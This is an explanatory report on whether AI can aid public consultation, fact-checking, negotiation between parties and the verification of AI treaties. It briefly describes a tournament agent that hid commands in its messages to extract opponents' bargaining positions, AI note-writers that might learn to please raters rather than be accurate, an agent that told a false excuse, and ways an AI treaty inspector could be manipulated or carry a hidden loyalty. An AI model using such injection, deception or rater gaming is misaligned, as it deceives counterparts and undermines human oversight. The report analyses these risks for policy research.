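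After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, California ran a consultation for survivors. Officials and disaster experts used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. Residents then cast 3,977 votes, an average of about 209 per option. Burying power lines received the most support, followed by better water systems for firefighting, more reliable emergency communications, help with finding financial support, and staff to guide people through building permits. Average support for these five options ranged from 82% to 92%. The results show broad agreement on the options, but not what people would give up to pay for them.

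The state lists many official actions under these headings. The first under power lines is the governor's March 2025 order to speed up the work. Industry Insider's *Engaged California Wraps L.A. Fire Listening Session* dates the consultation from March to August, so the order came months before residents had settled their priorities. The evidence that the consultation influenced rental assistance is slightly stronger, because the state says officials listened when renters asked not to be left out. A fair test of the consultation's influence would need a record of what officials intended beforehand and what they did differently afterwards.

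Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks the main obstacle to AI-enabled deliberation is now institutional. Public bodies often lack staff who can judge an AI system or enforce a contract with its supplier. In his example, a city receives 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which describe the effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An automated summary might put these under "community impact", and neither the residents nor the officials would notice that the specific concerns had been lost. He recommends showing participants how the system classified their comments and letting them object. He also wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves minority views as well as human analysts do, and would bar any tool that fails.

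### Establishing shared facts

None of these consultations can establish whether a claim is true, but Community Notes on X comes closer. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The algorithm predicts each rating by adding four terms:

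*rating = general term + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The general term reflects how generous raters are on average, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's own term captures the approval that the other terms don't explain. In the basic version, X shows a note if this term reaches 0.40.

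The algorithm starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until its predictions match the actual ratings as closely as possible. It infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without being given labels for left or right. It also penalises large numbers, more heavily for the note term than for viewpoints, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can.

Suppose the general term is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of −1 or +1. If we ignore the penalties, two notes might come out as follows.

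| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the −1 side | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the +1 side | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Share of raters on the −1 side | 90% | 50% |
| Simple average of all ratings | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.4 | 0 |
| Note's own term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

Note A has the higher simple average because most of its raters are on the side that likes it. The algorithm attributes that approval to viewpoint, predicting 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 for a rater at −1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 for a rater at +1. Note B succeeds because both sides like it. One party therefore can't get a note shown just by sending more raters.

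But the rule measures agreement rather than truth, so a false note can appear if both sides believe it, and an accurate one can stay hidden if it offends one side. The published notes seem fairly reliable. When Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines for a 2024 study in *JAMA*, they judged 97.5% entirely accurate. Vaccines have a large scientific literature, so notes on a disputed political event could well be less accurate.

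Coverage is much poorer. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes never appeared. Many of those probably deserved to stay hidden. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes, and found that X hadn't shown the notes to all users in 74% of cases. Requiring agreement across viewpoints probably makes notes more accurate, but raters fail to reach that agreement most often on the most divisive subjects.

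Notes also tend to arrive late. Slaughter and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post. These figures suggest that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues had earlier found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts when the feature was introduced widely, and they also suspected that the notes came too slowly.

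AI could write notes within minutes of a post. In July 2025 X began a trial that lets outside developers submit AI-written notes. People still rate the notes, and AI notes must pass the same test as human ones. AI should help with posts that nobody has written a note for, but it won't help an accurate note pass if one side refuses to endorse it. It could also produce more notes than the volunteers can rate. Li and colleagues, a group that includes X staff, warned in a 2025 paper that AI writers might learn to produce notes that raters find helpful whether or not they are accurate. Human rating would then be a weaker safeguard, a problem that also affects AI advisers more generally.

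AI may be more useful for combining notes that people have already written. De and colleagues had a language model draft merged "Supernotes" and used a simulated jury to choose among them, much as the Habermas Machine does. In an experiment, people preferred the Supernote to the best existing note about 75% of the time. Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants in a deliberation challenge each other's factual claims in a side discussion, where AI would help them find sources. The main group would see only the corrections that won broad support. An assembly on asylum policy could then correct some of its factual mistakes before voting.

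### Would deliberation still matter if people lost their leverage?

Even excellent deliberation needs someone in power to act on it. If automation removed workers' economic leverage, as *The Choice Transition* warns might happen, a ruler could safely ignore even a perfect summary of what the public wanted. Douglas raised this objection in his 2026 post. He thinks AI could help deliberation enormously and perhaps overcome one of democracy's old limitations. But if people have lost all their leverage, he considers better deliberation helpful, not obviously necessary and "definitely not sufficient".

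One reader agreed that deliberation isn't sufficient but thought Douglas undervalued it. The reader argued that people won't lose all their leverage at once. While they still have some, deliberation can help them find the priorities they share and press for those together, which could delay further losses. The reader didn't claim the delay would be permanent.

Suppose most voters would like a guaranteed share of the income from AI and a law against automating the whole army and police. If they discover that they agree while the government still depends on them, they can refuse to support anyone who opposes these policies. Ten years later, they may have lost that leverage and only be able to ask. This argument is therefore strongest for agreements that keep working after the leverage has gone. An annual payment would be easier to cancel than a ban on automated police, which would help to preserve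 people's bargaining power because a government that still needed human officers couldn't easily use force against everyone.

Officials in Kentucky and California kept full discretion over what to do with the results, even though participants could still vote them out. If deliberation is to slow citizens' loss of leverage, citizens probably need to get a binding commitment from officials to act on the results before they lose the power to insist on one.

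## Can AI help opposing parties reach agreements?

A government that knows what its public would accept still has to reach agreement with people who want something different. AI could advise one side, bargain for it, or act as a neutral mediator that hears both sides in confidence. AI agents can already make ordinary commercial deals for people, but there is hardly any evidence from diplomacy. There is also an obstacle, known from economic theory, that faster bargaining can't remove.

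### Advisers, agents and mediators

An AI adviser helps most with options that nobody has explored. Suppose two governments are negotiating over inspections and chip exports. Getting its way on inspections is worth 8 points to the first government and 2 to the second, and the values are reversed for exports. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 8. This trade is easy to spot, but eight issues with three options each allow 6,561 packages. An adviser could check them all against its own side's priorities, although it would have to guess the other side's.

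An AI agent that bargains for one side also saves time and makes it easier to include many parties. In a podcast about her work on these tools, Vaintrob observes that negotiators often limit the number of parties because the process is complicated. Each new draft takes research, informal conversations and sometimes a vote, so negotiators revise a proposal only a few times. AI delegates could go through far more drafts before people had to accept or reject one. Ten governments would need 45 conversations to consult each other in pairs, which would be far less work for software than for diplomats.

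A mediator can help when revealing a secret would weaken a party's bargaining position. Vaintrob and her interviewer discuss a source who wants to sell a news story. If the source tells the journalist the story first, the journalist no longer needs to pay, but the journalist won't pay without knowing whether the story is any good. An AI system that both trusted could read the story, tell the journalist what it was worth, and then be reset to its state before reading it. They imagine two nuclear-armed states using something similar. Each might be willing to give up some weapons, but admitting this would weaken its position if the talks failed.

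### Why some worthwhile deals fail

However, a confidential mediator doesn't remove the reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that when each side's valuation is private, no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade if both sides are free to stay out when they expect to lose and no outsider puts in money. The proof assumes that the possible valuations overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.

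In the standard example, a seller owns an object worth between 0 and 1 to her, and its value to the buyer also lies between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, and each person knows only their own. If they traded whenever the buyer valued the object more, the gain would average 1/6, counting cases with no trade as zero. The best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

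Let *g* be the gap between the two values. Positive gaps have probability density 1 − *g*, because there are fewer ways to get a large gap than a small one. The average gain is therefore the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) over the gaps at which trade happens. If every worthwhile trade happened, the integral would run from 0 to 1 and equal 1/6. Under the procedure, it runs from 1/4 to 1 and equals 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gain. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

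One simple game achieves this result. Both people write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. If both play their best strategies, the seller asks for 1/4 plus two-thirds of her true value, and the buyer offers 1/12 plus two-thirds of his. If the object is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him, she asks for 0.52 and he offers 0.48, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited them both. Neither has made a mistake, because exaggerating loses some deals but improves the price in the others.

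The proof covers every possible set of bargaining rules, so even a million rounds of offers wouldn't help. It also covers a broker who hears each side in confidence, because a party that gains by pretending during ordinary bargaining can gain in the same way by lying to the broker. Faster bargaining can produce deals that negotiators missed because they ran out of time or didn't think of them, but it can't save deals that fail because each side is holding out for better terms.

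Even a very crude procedure does fairly well in this example. If a neutral party announces a price of 1/2 and trade happens only when both sides accept, the average gain is 1/8, or 75% of what is possible. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, notes that with an announced price, people do best by answering honestly even if they badly misjudge their opponent. He also finds that the impossibility result is less absolute if people don't reason as far ahead as the theory assumes, though their incentives still prevent some worthwhile trades.

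An outsider could pay to remove the incentive to lie. Suppose a mediator charges the buyer the seller's stated value and pays the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so they may as well be honest, and every worthwhile trade happens. But the mediator loses the whole gain on each trade, an average of 1/6. A rich government that badly wanted peace between two others might accept that loss, but two rivals negotiating alone couldn't cover it.

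### What a machine that checks secrets would change

The limit applies because the mediator has only each side's word for what a deal is worth to it. If a trusted machine could verify both values, it could simply choose a price between them. Even rough verification would help a lot. In the standard example, suppose a machine can establish only whether each value is above or below 1/2:

- If the seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it, a price of 1/2 always works. This happens a quarter of the time and accounts for most of the possible gain.
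- If both values are in the same half, the original problem returns on a smaller scale, and the two people can again get 84% of what is available.
- If the seller's value is above 1/2 and the buyer's is below it, there is no worthwhile trade to lose.

In total, they can get at least 96% of the possible gain. A government might let such a machine read its cost estimates or military assessments if the machine revealed only a proposed deal. The government could refuse, but refusing would also reveal information, since a buyer who really couldn't pay much would be glad to prove it.

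A state could forge its records, and some important facts, such as how badly a president wants a treaty before an election, may not be written down anywhere. Verification would therefore work better for the size of a stockpile than for a leader's willingness to compromise.

Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is also sometimes possible if the amount people will pay for something depends on how rich they are, which the original proof rules out. The paper also notes that the losses shrink towards zero in markets with many buyers and sellers, but this is little help to two nuclear powers, which can't go elsewhere for a better offer. Their negotiations are also more complicated than the sale of one object. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, gives international agreements as an example of bargaining over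 several connected issues, and treats private information as a serious obstacle there too.

### From a board game to a tournament

In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero showed that software could bargain in ordinary English with people who had reason to deceive it. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private, without binding promises, and then move their armies simultaneously. Over 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had taken part more than once. Some of its success came from strategy rather than negotiation, because it also had a planning program that predicted other players' moves. Since players win at each other's expense, the results are little evidence of whether AI can find deals that suit everyone.

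Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a tournament at MIT in February 2025. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations with each other. The agents haggled over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The tenancy and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on one issue in return for another. The judges considered how much an agent won for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how quickly they finished, and what impression the agent left.

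*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found that friendly AI agents generally did better than ruthless ones because they reached agreement more often, though many participants had expected the ruthless agents to win. In an early analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, friendly agents got somewhat worse terms when they reached a deal, while domineering agents got better ones. The researchers didn't assign friendliness at random, so people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is far behind today's best.

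Before making an offer, the overall winner worked out its goals, when it should walk away, and what the other side probably wanted, and it took precautions to keep this plan secret. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gains and the 93rd for its own gains.

The agent that won the most for itself hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed for more whenever they offered less than those positions allowed. Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large businesses. A human diplomat would have ignored such a command, but an AI delegate given its government's lowest acceptable terms could reveal them in seconds. The tactic left opponents with a terrible impression, which lowered the agent's overall ranking, but a state might not care about that in a single high-stakes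 negotiation.

In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a later experiment in which people and machines played the same games. They found that people and language models did about equally well overall. Specialised agents that used formal probability calculations gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive offers.

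### Did people with weaker agents notice?

The most realistic of these tests used people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they might buy or sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded with the others on the company's messaging system, without consulting the employee again. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and that the employees then exchanged the goods.

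The researchers also ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, they randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants didn't know about this. The table shows what difference the stronger model made.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
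| Deals per person | About 2 more | No |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | No |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | No |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 percentage points higher | Possibly |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | Yes |

The average price was about $20, so people with weaker agents did noticeably worse. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

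Anthropic concludes that people didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. But the evidence is thin, because only 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Even if two-thirds of people could tell the difference, a sample of 28 would give a statistically significant result only a little more than a third of the time. On the other hand, these people compared their results from all four markets side by side, which a real customer could never do. A country with a weaker AI negotiator would find it just as hard to know what a better one would have won.

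Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once the researchers adjusted for the higher prices those sellers had asked for at the start, but instructions mattered a great deal in the MIT tournament. The two results may be compatible, since tournament participants spent days refining detailed instructions while Anthropic's staff gave a brief interview.

The agents also made mistakes that would matter more in a treaty negotiation. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely claimed to have been busy moving house. People may still accept a somewhat worse deal if it saves them effort. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists on AI agents in markets, discusses this trade-off. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

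### Is anyone using this in diplomacy?

Businesses have used automated negotiators for several years. In 2022 Walmart began using software from a company called Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff had no time to negotiate individually. The two sides already do business together, and courts can enforce their agreements.

There is very little public evidence that AI has negotiated or mediated an agreement between governments or armed groups. The United Nations has used AI-assisted online dialogues to ask people in Libya and Yemen what they wanted from peace processes, but that is public consultation rather than mediation. Diplomats may well use chatbots privately for advice, such as help with drafting texts or preparing for meetings, but nobody has shown that this has led to better agreements. Vaintrob says she is quite worried about whether people will adopt negotiation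 tools at all.

A useful first trial might give some pairs of negotiators an AI mediator and others a human one, in a low-stakes dispute over several issues. Researchers could then ask each side in confidence whether they had missed a better deal. The Habermas Machine's trials don't show how well an AI would mediate such a dispute, because participants were agreeing on a statement and had nothing of their own to give up.

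### An agent for everyone

The most ambitious proposal would have AI agents bargain over much of daily life. It comes from *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* by Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. Like Ammann, he starts from the idea that many good deals never happen because they take too much work. He proposes that everyone have an agent that knows their preferences in detail and negotiates for them constantly. If you had a child with asthma, your agent could charge diesel trucks for driving down your street. A truck's agent would pay or choose another route, while a neighbour in labour could drive to hospital for free.

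Krier also applies this to building disputes. A developer would have to offer a price that every affected homeowner accepted. Homeowners would privately state the lowest payment they would take, and software would combine their answers into a single offer. Krier argues that homeowners would do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating might prevent a deal and wouldn't increase their own payment.

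That last point isn't always true. Suppose ten homeowners must all agree, everyone receives the same payment, and the most reluctant would accept $40,000. If the developer can afford $60,000 each, that homeowner can claim to need $50,000 and everyone gets $10,000 more. But a homeowner who overestimates the developer's limit and asks for $65,000 stops the project. The same private-information problem makes buyers and sellers miss worthwhile trades. Krier does expect some people to demand absurd prices, and suggests taxing them on the values they claim.

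Krier acknowledges that somebody must also decide who starts with which rights. If factories have a right to pollute, residents must pay them to stop, and if residents have a right to clean air, factories must pay them for permission to pollute. Even if bargaining took no effort, a poor farmer who needs cash immediately might sell his right to clean air cheaply. Krier would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, which he thinks AI agents could improve.

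A reader on the Cosmos Institute blog, which published the essay, objected that a world of contracts for everything could favour people with better agents, who would mostly be the rich. Krier suggests vouchers or publicly funded agents for people who can't afford their own. In Anthropic's experiment, everyone had a free agent and those with Haiku still did worse, which suggests that subsidised agents would need to be roughly as good as other people's. Another reader thought some effort is useful because it shows what people really want. AI has already made it so easy to send tailored job applications that employers find it harder to tell who is serious.

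One critic who likes the general idea complains that Krier seems to be waiting for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The critic says that many of the parts already exist and that personal agents are only one of many possible tools. Krier does write as if the big changes will come "once we have AGI agents", though he expects people to begin with small matters such as the office thermostat. Anthropic's staff market shows that simple versions don't need AGI. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for a British government agency, argues that AI is already making it much cheaper to find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements.

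Krier accepts that bargaining can't deal with someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen. He would have the state prohibit anything that might cause a catastrophe, and he relies on courts to make the trucking company pay what it owes. Two governments negotiating over AI have no such court to enforce their agreement, so each would need its own way of checking that the other was keeping its word.

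## Can AI help rival states verify a treaty on AI?

Two governments that agree to limit AI need to know where the advanced chips are, what the large computers are running, and whether either side has a secret project. Chip records, inspectors and monitoring devices would provide most of the evidence. AI could help people sort through it, and might also inspect secret material and report only whether its owner was complying. That could persuade governments to accept much closer inspection, but nobody has yet shown that such an inspector would be secure enough for rival states to rely on.

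### What would inspectors have to check?

Developers train the most advanced AI on thousands of specialised chips over several months. Governments can count and guard chips, which they can't do with ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a small number of companies have the necessary computing power.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into checking declared computing and looking for undeclared computing. Suppose a company declares that a data centre spent March answering customers' questions with an approved model. Inspectors need evidence that this model produced the answers and that it passed any safety tests the treaty requires. They also need to know that the data centre had no capacity left over for a secret training run, and that the country has no hidden data centres.

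The same paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep a log of what they run | A supplier could build in a back door, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and software compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
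| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much computing took place, and separate computers repeat parts of the declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report breaches in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

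States could start using the last three fairly soon, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress.

Satellite images can supplement all of these. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check, because public information about data centres is often incomplete. But the images can't show what the chips are computing.

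### Why might a state refuse thorough inspection?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose a state to attack. An inspector checking that a military data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn what the centre does and how to disable it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and describes it as the central political challenge for some AI treaties. Lawfare points out that companies also worry that competitors could learn the methods that give them their lead.

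The earlier race example shows how this can prevent a treaty. If a race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, a mutual pause is worth 5 to each state and a race is worth 4.2. A state gains only 0.8 from the pause, so it won't sign if it expects inspection to expose secrets worth more than that. Light inspection might expose secrets worth only 0.2 but miss most cheating, while thorough inspection might catch nearly all cheating but expose secrets worth 1. Unless some level of inspection in between catches enough cheating and exposes few enough secrets, the states won't sign a treaty, even though both would prefer an honest pause.

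Better verification technology can make a treaty possible. Harack and colleagues give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which became possible partly because of new ways to verify missiles.

### What would AI add?

The simpler use of AI would be to sift through monitoring data. It could search satellite images for unreported construction, compare chip shipments with customs records, and look for data centres that use more power than their declared work requires. This would save much time but rarely prove a breach. Suppose a country has 20,000 large industrial buildings, four of which hide data centres. A program that flags 95% of the hidden data centres and 1% of the other buildings would produce about 204 flags, about four of them correct. Inspectors could visit 204 buildings much more easily than 20,000, but a government that treated every flag as proof of a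 violation would nearly always be wrong.

A state that cheats on the treaty would have AI too. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article from the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but will also fill the world with disinformation and noise, so human spies will become more important. If that's right, whistleblowers and interviews would still matter after the monitoring devices are ready.

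The more ambitious job is that of an inspector that can read secrets without passing them on, a form of structured transparency. *Auditor in a box* discusses research in which a capable AI model acts as a third party that both sides trust. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system that could supply it with evidence. With an AI inspector added, it would work roughly like this:

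1. Network taps record what passes through the data centre. The operator keeps the records and gives the other country only a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The other country later picks some of the records at random.
3. The operator loads those records into an isolated computer, which checks them against the fingerprints and repeats some of the calculations.
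4. The AI inspector examines the material and releases an answer in the agreed form, such as "compliant" or "breach".
5. Both sides watch while the operator erases the computer's memory.

Ordinary software can compare fingerprints and repeat calculations, and it is easier to check than an AI model. AI is more useful when compliance is a matter of judgement. For example, a treaty might forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would then have to read code, experimental results and messages between researchers, and work out what they were for. Humans could do this, but they would remember what they read and could pass it on.

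### What would the inspector need?

Rival states would want at least four assurances before they relied on an AI inspector:

- Both sides must trust the model. Either could have trained a hidden loyalty into it, so each would want to examine how it was made and test it for a long time.
- Each side needs proof that the agreed model is the one running. A fingerprint can identify the model's file, but somebody may have tampered with the chips that run it. Baker and colleagues list reliable ways of comparing a finished chip with its published design among the problems still to solve.
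- The operator must not be able to fake the inputs. Fingerprints prevent later changes, but they don't help if the taps missed a cable or recorded a staged performance.
- The model must resist manipulation. A state could hide commands in its records that tell the inspector to report compliance, much as one agent did to its opponents in MIT's negotiation tournament.

The first and last of these conflict. If both governments can study the model for months, a government that plans to cheat can practise on its own copy until it finds a trick that works. The two sides could choose at random from several approved models just before each inspection. They could also use more than one model, but would then need a rule for what happens when the models disagree.

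Leaks are another problem. A large AI model might occupy a trillion bytes, so smuggling it out through a channel that carries 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years. But a page of text describing a new training method could be sent in less than a minute. Limiting the inspector's output therefore protects models much better than ideas. Even yes-or-no answers could give away a military secret if the other side chose enough of the questions.

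It is hard to prove that the inspector's memory has been completely erased. In one early test, wiping a single rack of AI hardware took about a day and apparently missed part of its memory. The delay might be acceptable for an inspection computer, which would be far smaller than a working data centre.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a way to avoid the hardest hardware problem, which is making a chip that both sides trust. The two sides would instead repeat calculations on different machines, compare the results, and physically watch the equipment. Everyone would need to trust only some simple components that people can inspect directly. A longer account of the design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, includes a request for readers to find flaws in the design before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

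### Can inspectors ask the right questions?

An inspector that gives only agreed answers can't report a danger nobody thought to ask about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem when it asked AI companies about the risk of losing control of their systems. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR researcher, the team had to justify each question in advance and couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a few METR staff could see and discuss all the answers. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

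Plan A's open research would avoid this. Outsiders could notice a worrying practice without knowing beforehand what to look for, and could easily see whether a company had stopped it. Model files and customer data would stay private. The METR researcher likes the idea but doesn't expect it to happen, because it would destroy the value of companies' trade secrets and give up much of America's lead. An AI inspector would reveal less, which makes it easier to accept but also less useful. It might be more useful if it could ask its own follow-up questions inside the secure computer, though the operator would then have to trust its discretion.

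*Auditor in a box* also separates engineering problems from the problem of agreeing on what the inspector should do and what happens when it makes a mistake. Problems of agreement come up even when METR audits a friendly company, so audits within one country could be useful practice for a treaty.

### How likely must detection be?

Imperfect verification can still deter cheating. In the race example with a 30% risk of catastrophe, a state gets 5 for an honest pause, 7 for cheating unnoticed and 4.2 for cheating if its rival finds out in time. An honest pause is therefore the better choice when the chance of timely detection is above about 71%.

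Several weak methods can together give a good chance of catching a cheat. Three independent methods that each had a 35% chance would have a combined chance of about 73%, though it would be lower if one corrupt official could disable all three. Inspectors can also check work at random. If they check 1% of all work and a secret training run consists of 200 pieces, they have about an 87% chance of examining at least one of those pieces, although they would still have to recognise it as illicit.

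Heavier penalties lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If sanctions or the loss of data centres cut a caught cheat's payoff from 4.2 to 3, a 50% chance of detection would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, wants the data centres that countries build after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, according to Rodriguez and Cox. His main reason is that a resumed race would otherwise go much faster than the first, because everyone would have more chips. The researcher Tom Davidson had criticised Plan A for piling up this "dry tinder".

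False alarms reduce the reward for honesty, because a state may lose the pause even if it complies. If each false alarm restarted the race and an honest state had a 10% chance of one, compliance would be worth 4.92 instead of 5, and the necessary detection rate would rise from 71% to 74%. That effect is small, but false alarms could also end the treaty. If two honest states each had a 10% chance of being falsely accused every year, the chance of ten years without a false accusation would be only 12%. If the yearly chance were 1%, it would be 82%.

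Innocent work could cause false alarms because the same calculation on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same result. In a discussion of the *System overview*, one commenter accepted that engineers can largely fix this when a model is answering questions. The problem is harder to fix in training, because each step depends on the previous one and inspectors can't easily repeat a random sample. The commenter also pointed out that the usual argument for deterrence assumes an alarm means somebody cheated.

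### How close are the proposals to working?

Harack and colleagues divide possible agreements by how well states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify that their partners were using pooled resources for a shared project. They couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after the five years. Detailed rules for AI weapons would still be difficult to verify then, because weapons are mobile and armies won't want foreigners examining them.

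These estimates allow for conditions that would make verification harder. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military uses of AI. Their scheme would put special monitoring hardware in data centres. The two sides would also jointly verify a separate data centre, possibly in a neutral country, that could analyse private information and run an AI inspector.

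Plan A is more optimistic, estimating one or two years for its monitoring equipment, but its inspectors would start with an easier task. In the first year, while new training was halted, they would have to show only that data centres were running existing models.

A rack of AI chips answering customers' queries mostly sends and receives text, while racks training a model together usually have to exchange enormous updates. If inspectors removed the fast connections between racks and limited each rack to ten million bytes per second, sending one full update for a trillion-byte model would take more than a day. Researchers are developing training methods that exchange far less data, so nobody knows how much the limit would slow someone determined to cheat.

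Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A's hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The engineering is less certain. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says engineers still don't know whether splitting the light in a fibre-optic cable leaves a strong enough signal, or whether factories can make taps that handle the volume of traffic. He wants pilot projects to begin with data centres that only run existing models. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo is confident that verification is possible, but it works on this hardware and has an interest in saying so.

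### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The strictest of these proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It provides the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid new training runs of that size. People could keep using existing models.

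The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 running at half speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Small groups could therefore carry out some training without the required approval, but they would struggle to reach the forbidden scale without exceeding the chip limit.

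The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one is today. Compliance with this restriction would be much harder to verify than the number of chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers, and an AI inspector could help distinguish forbidden research from ordinary work. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, and that inspections might expose sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian control.

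### Could a secret project succeed?

Plan A allows far more AI development, so its main danger is that a government complies in public while its secret project gets ahead. Nearly all advanced chips come from a few companies and factories in America, China or countries that depend on those two. Inspectors would watch the factories and trace existing chips through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

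The AI Futures Project's modelling for *Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving America unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% confidence interval, so the model implies a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The estimate also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It assumes that America carries out the plan competently and that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal, though a government that expected a treaty could start earlier.

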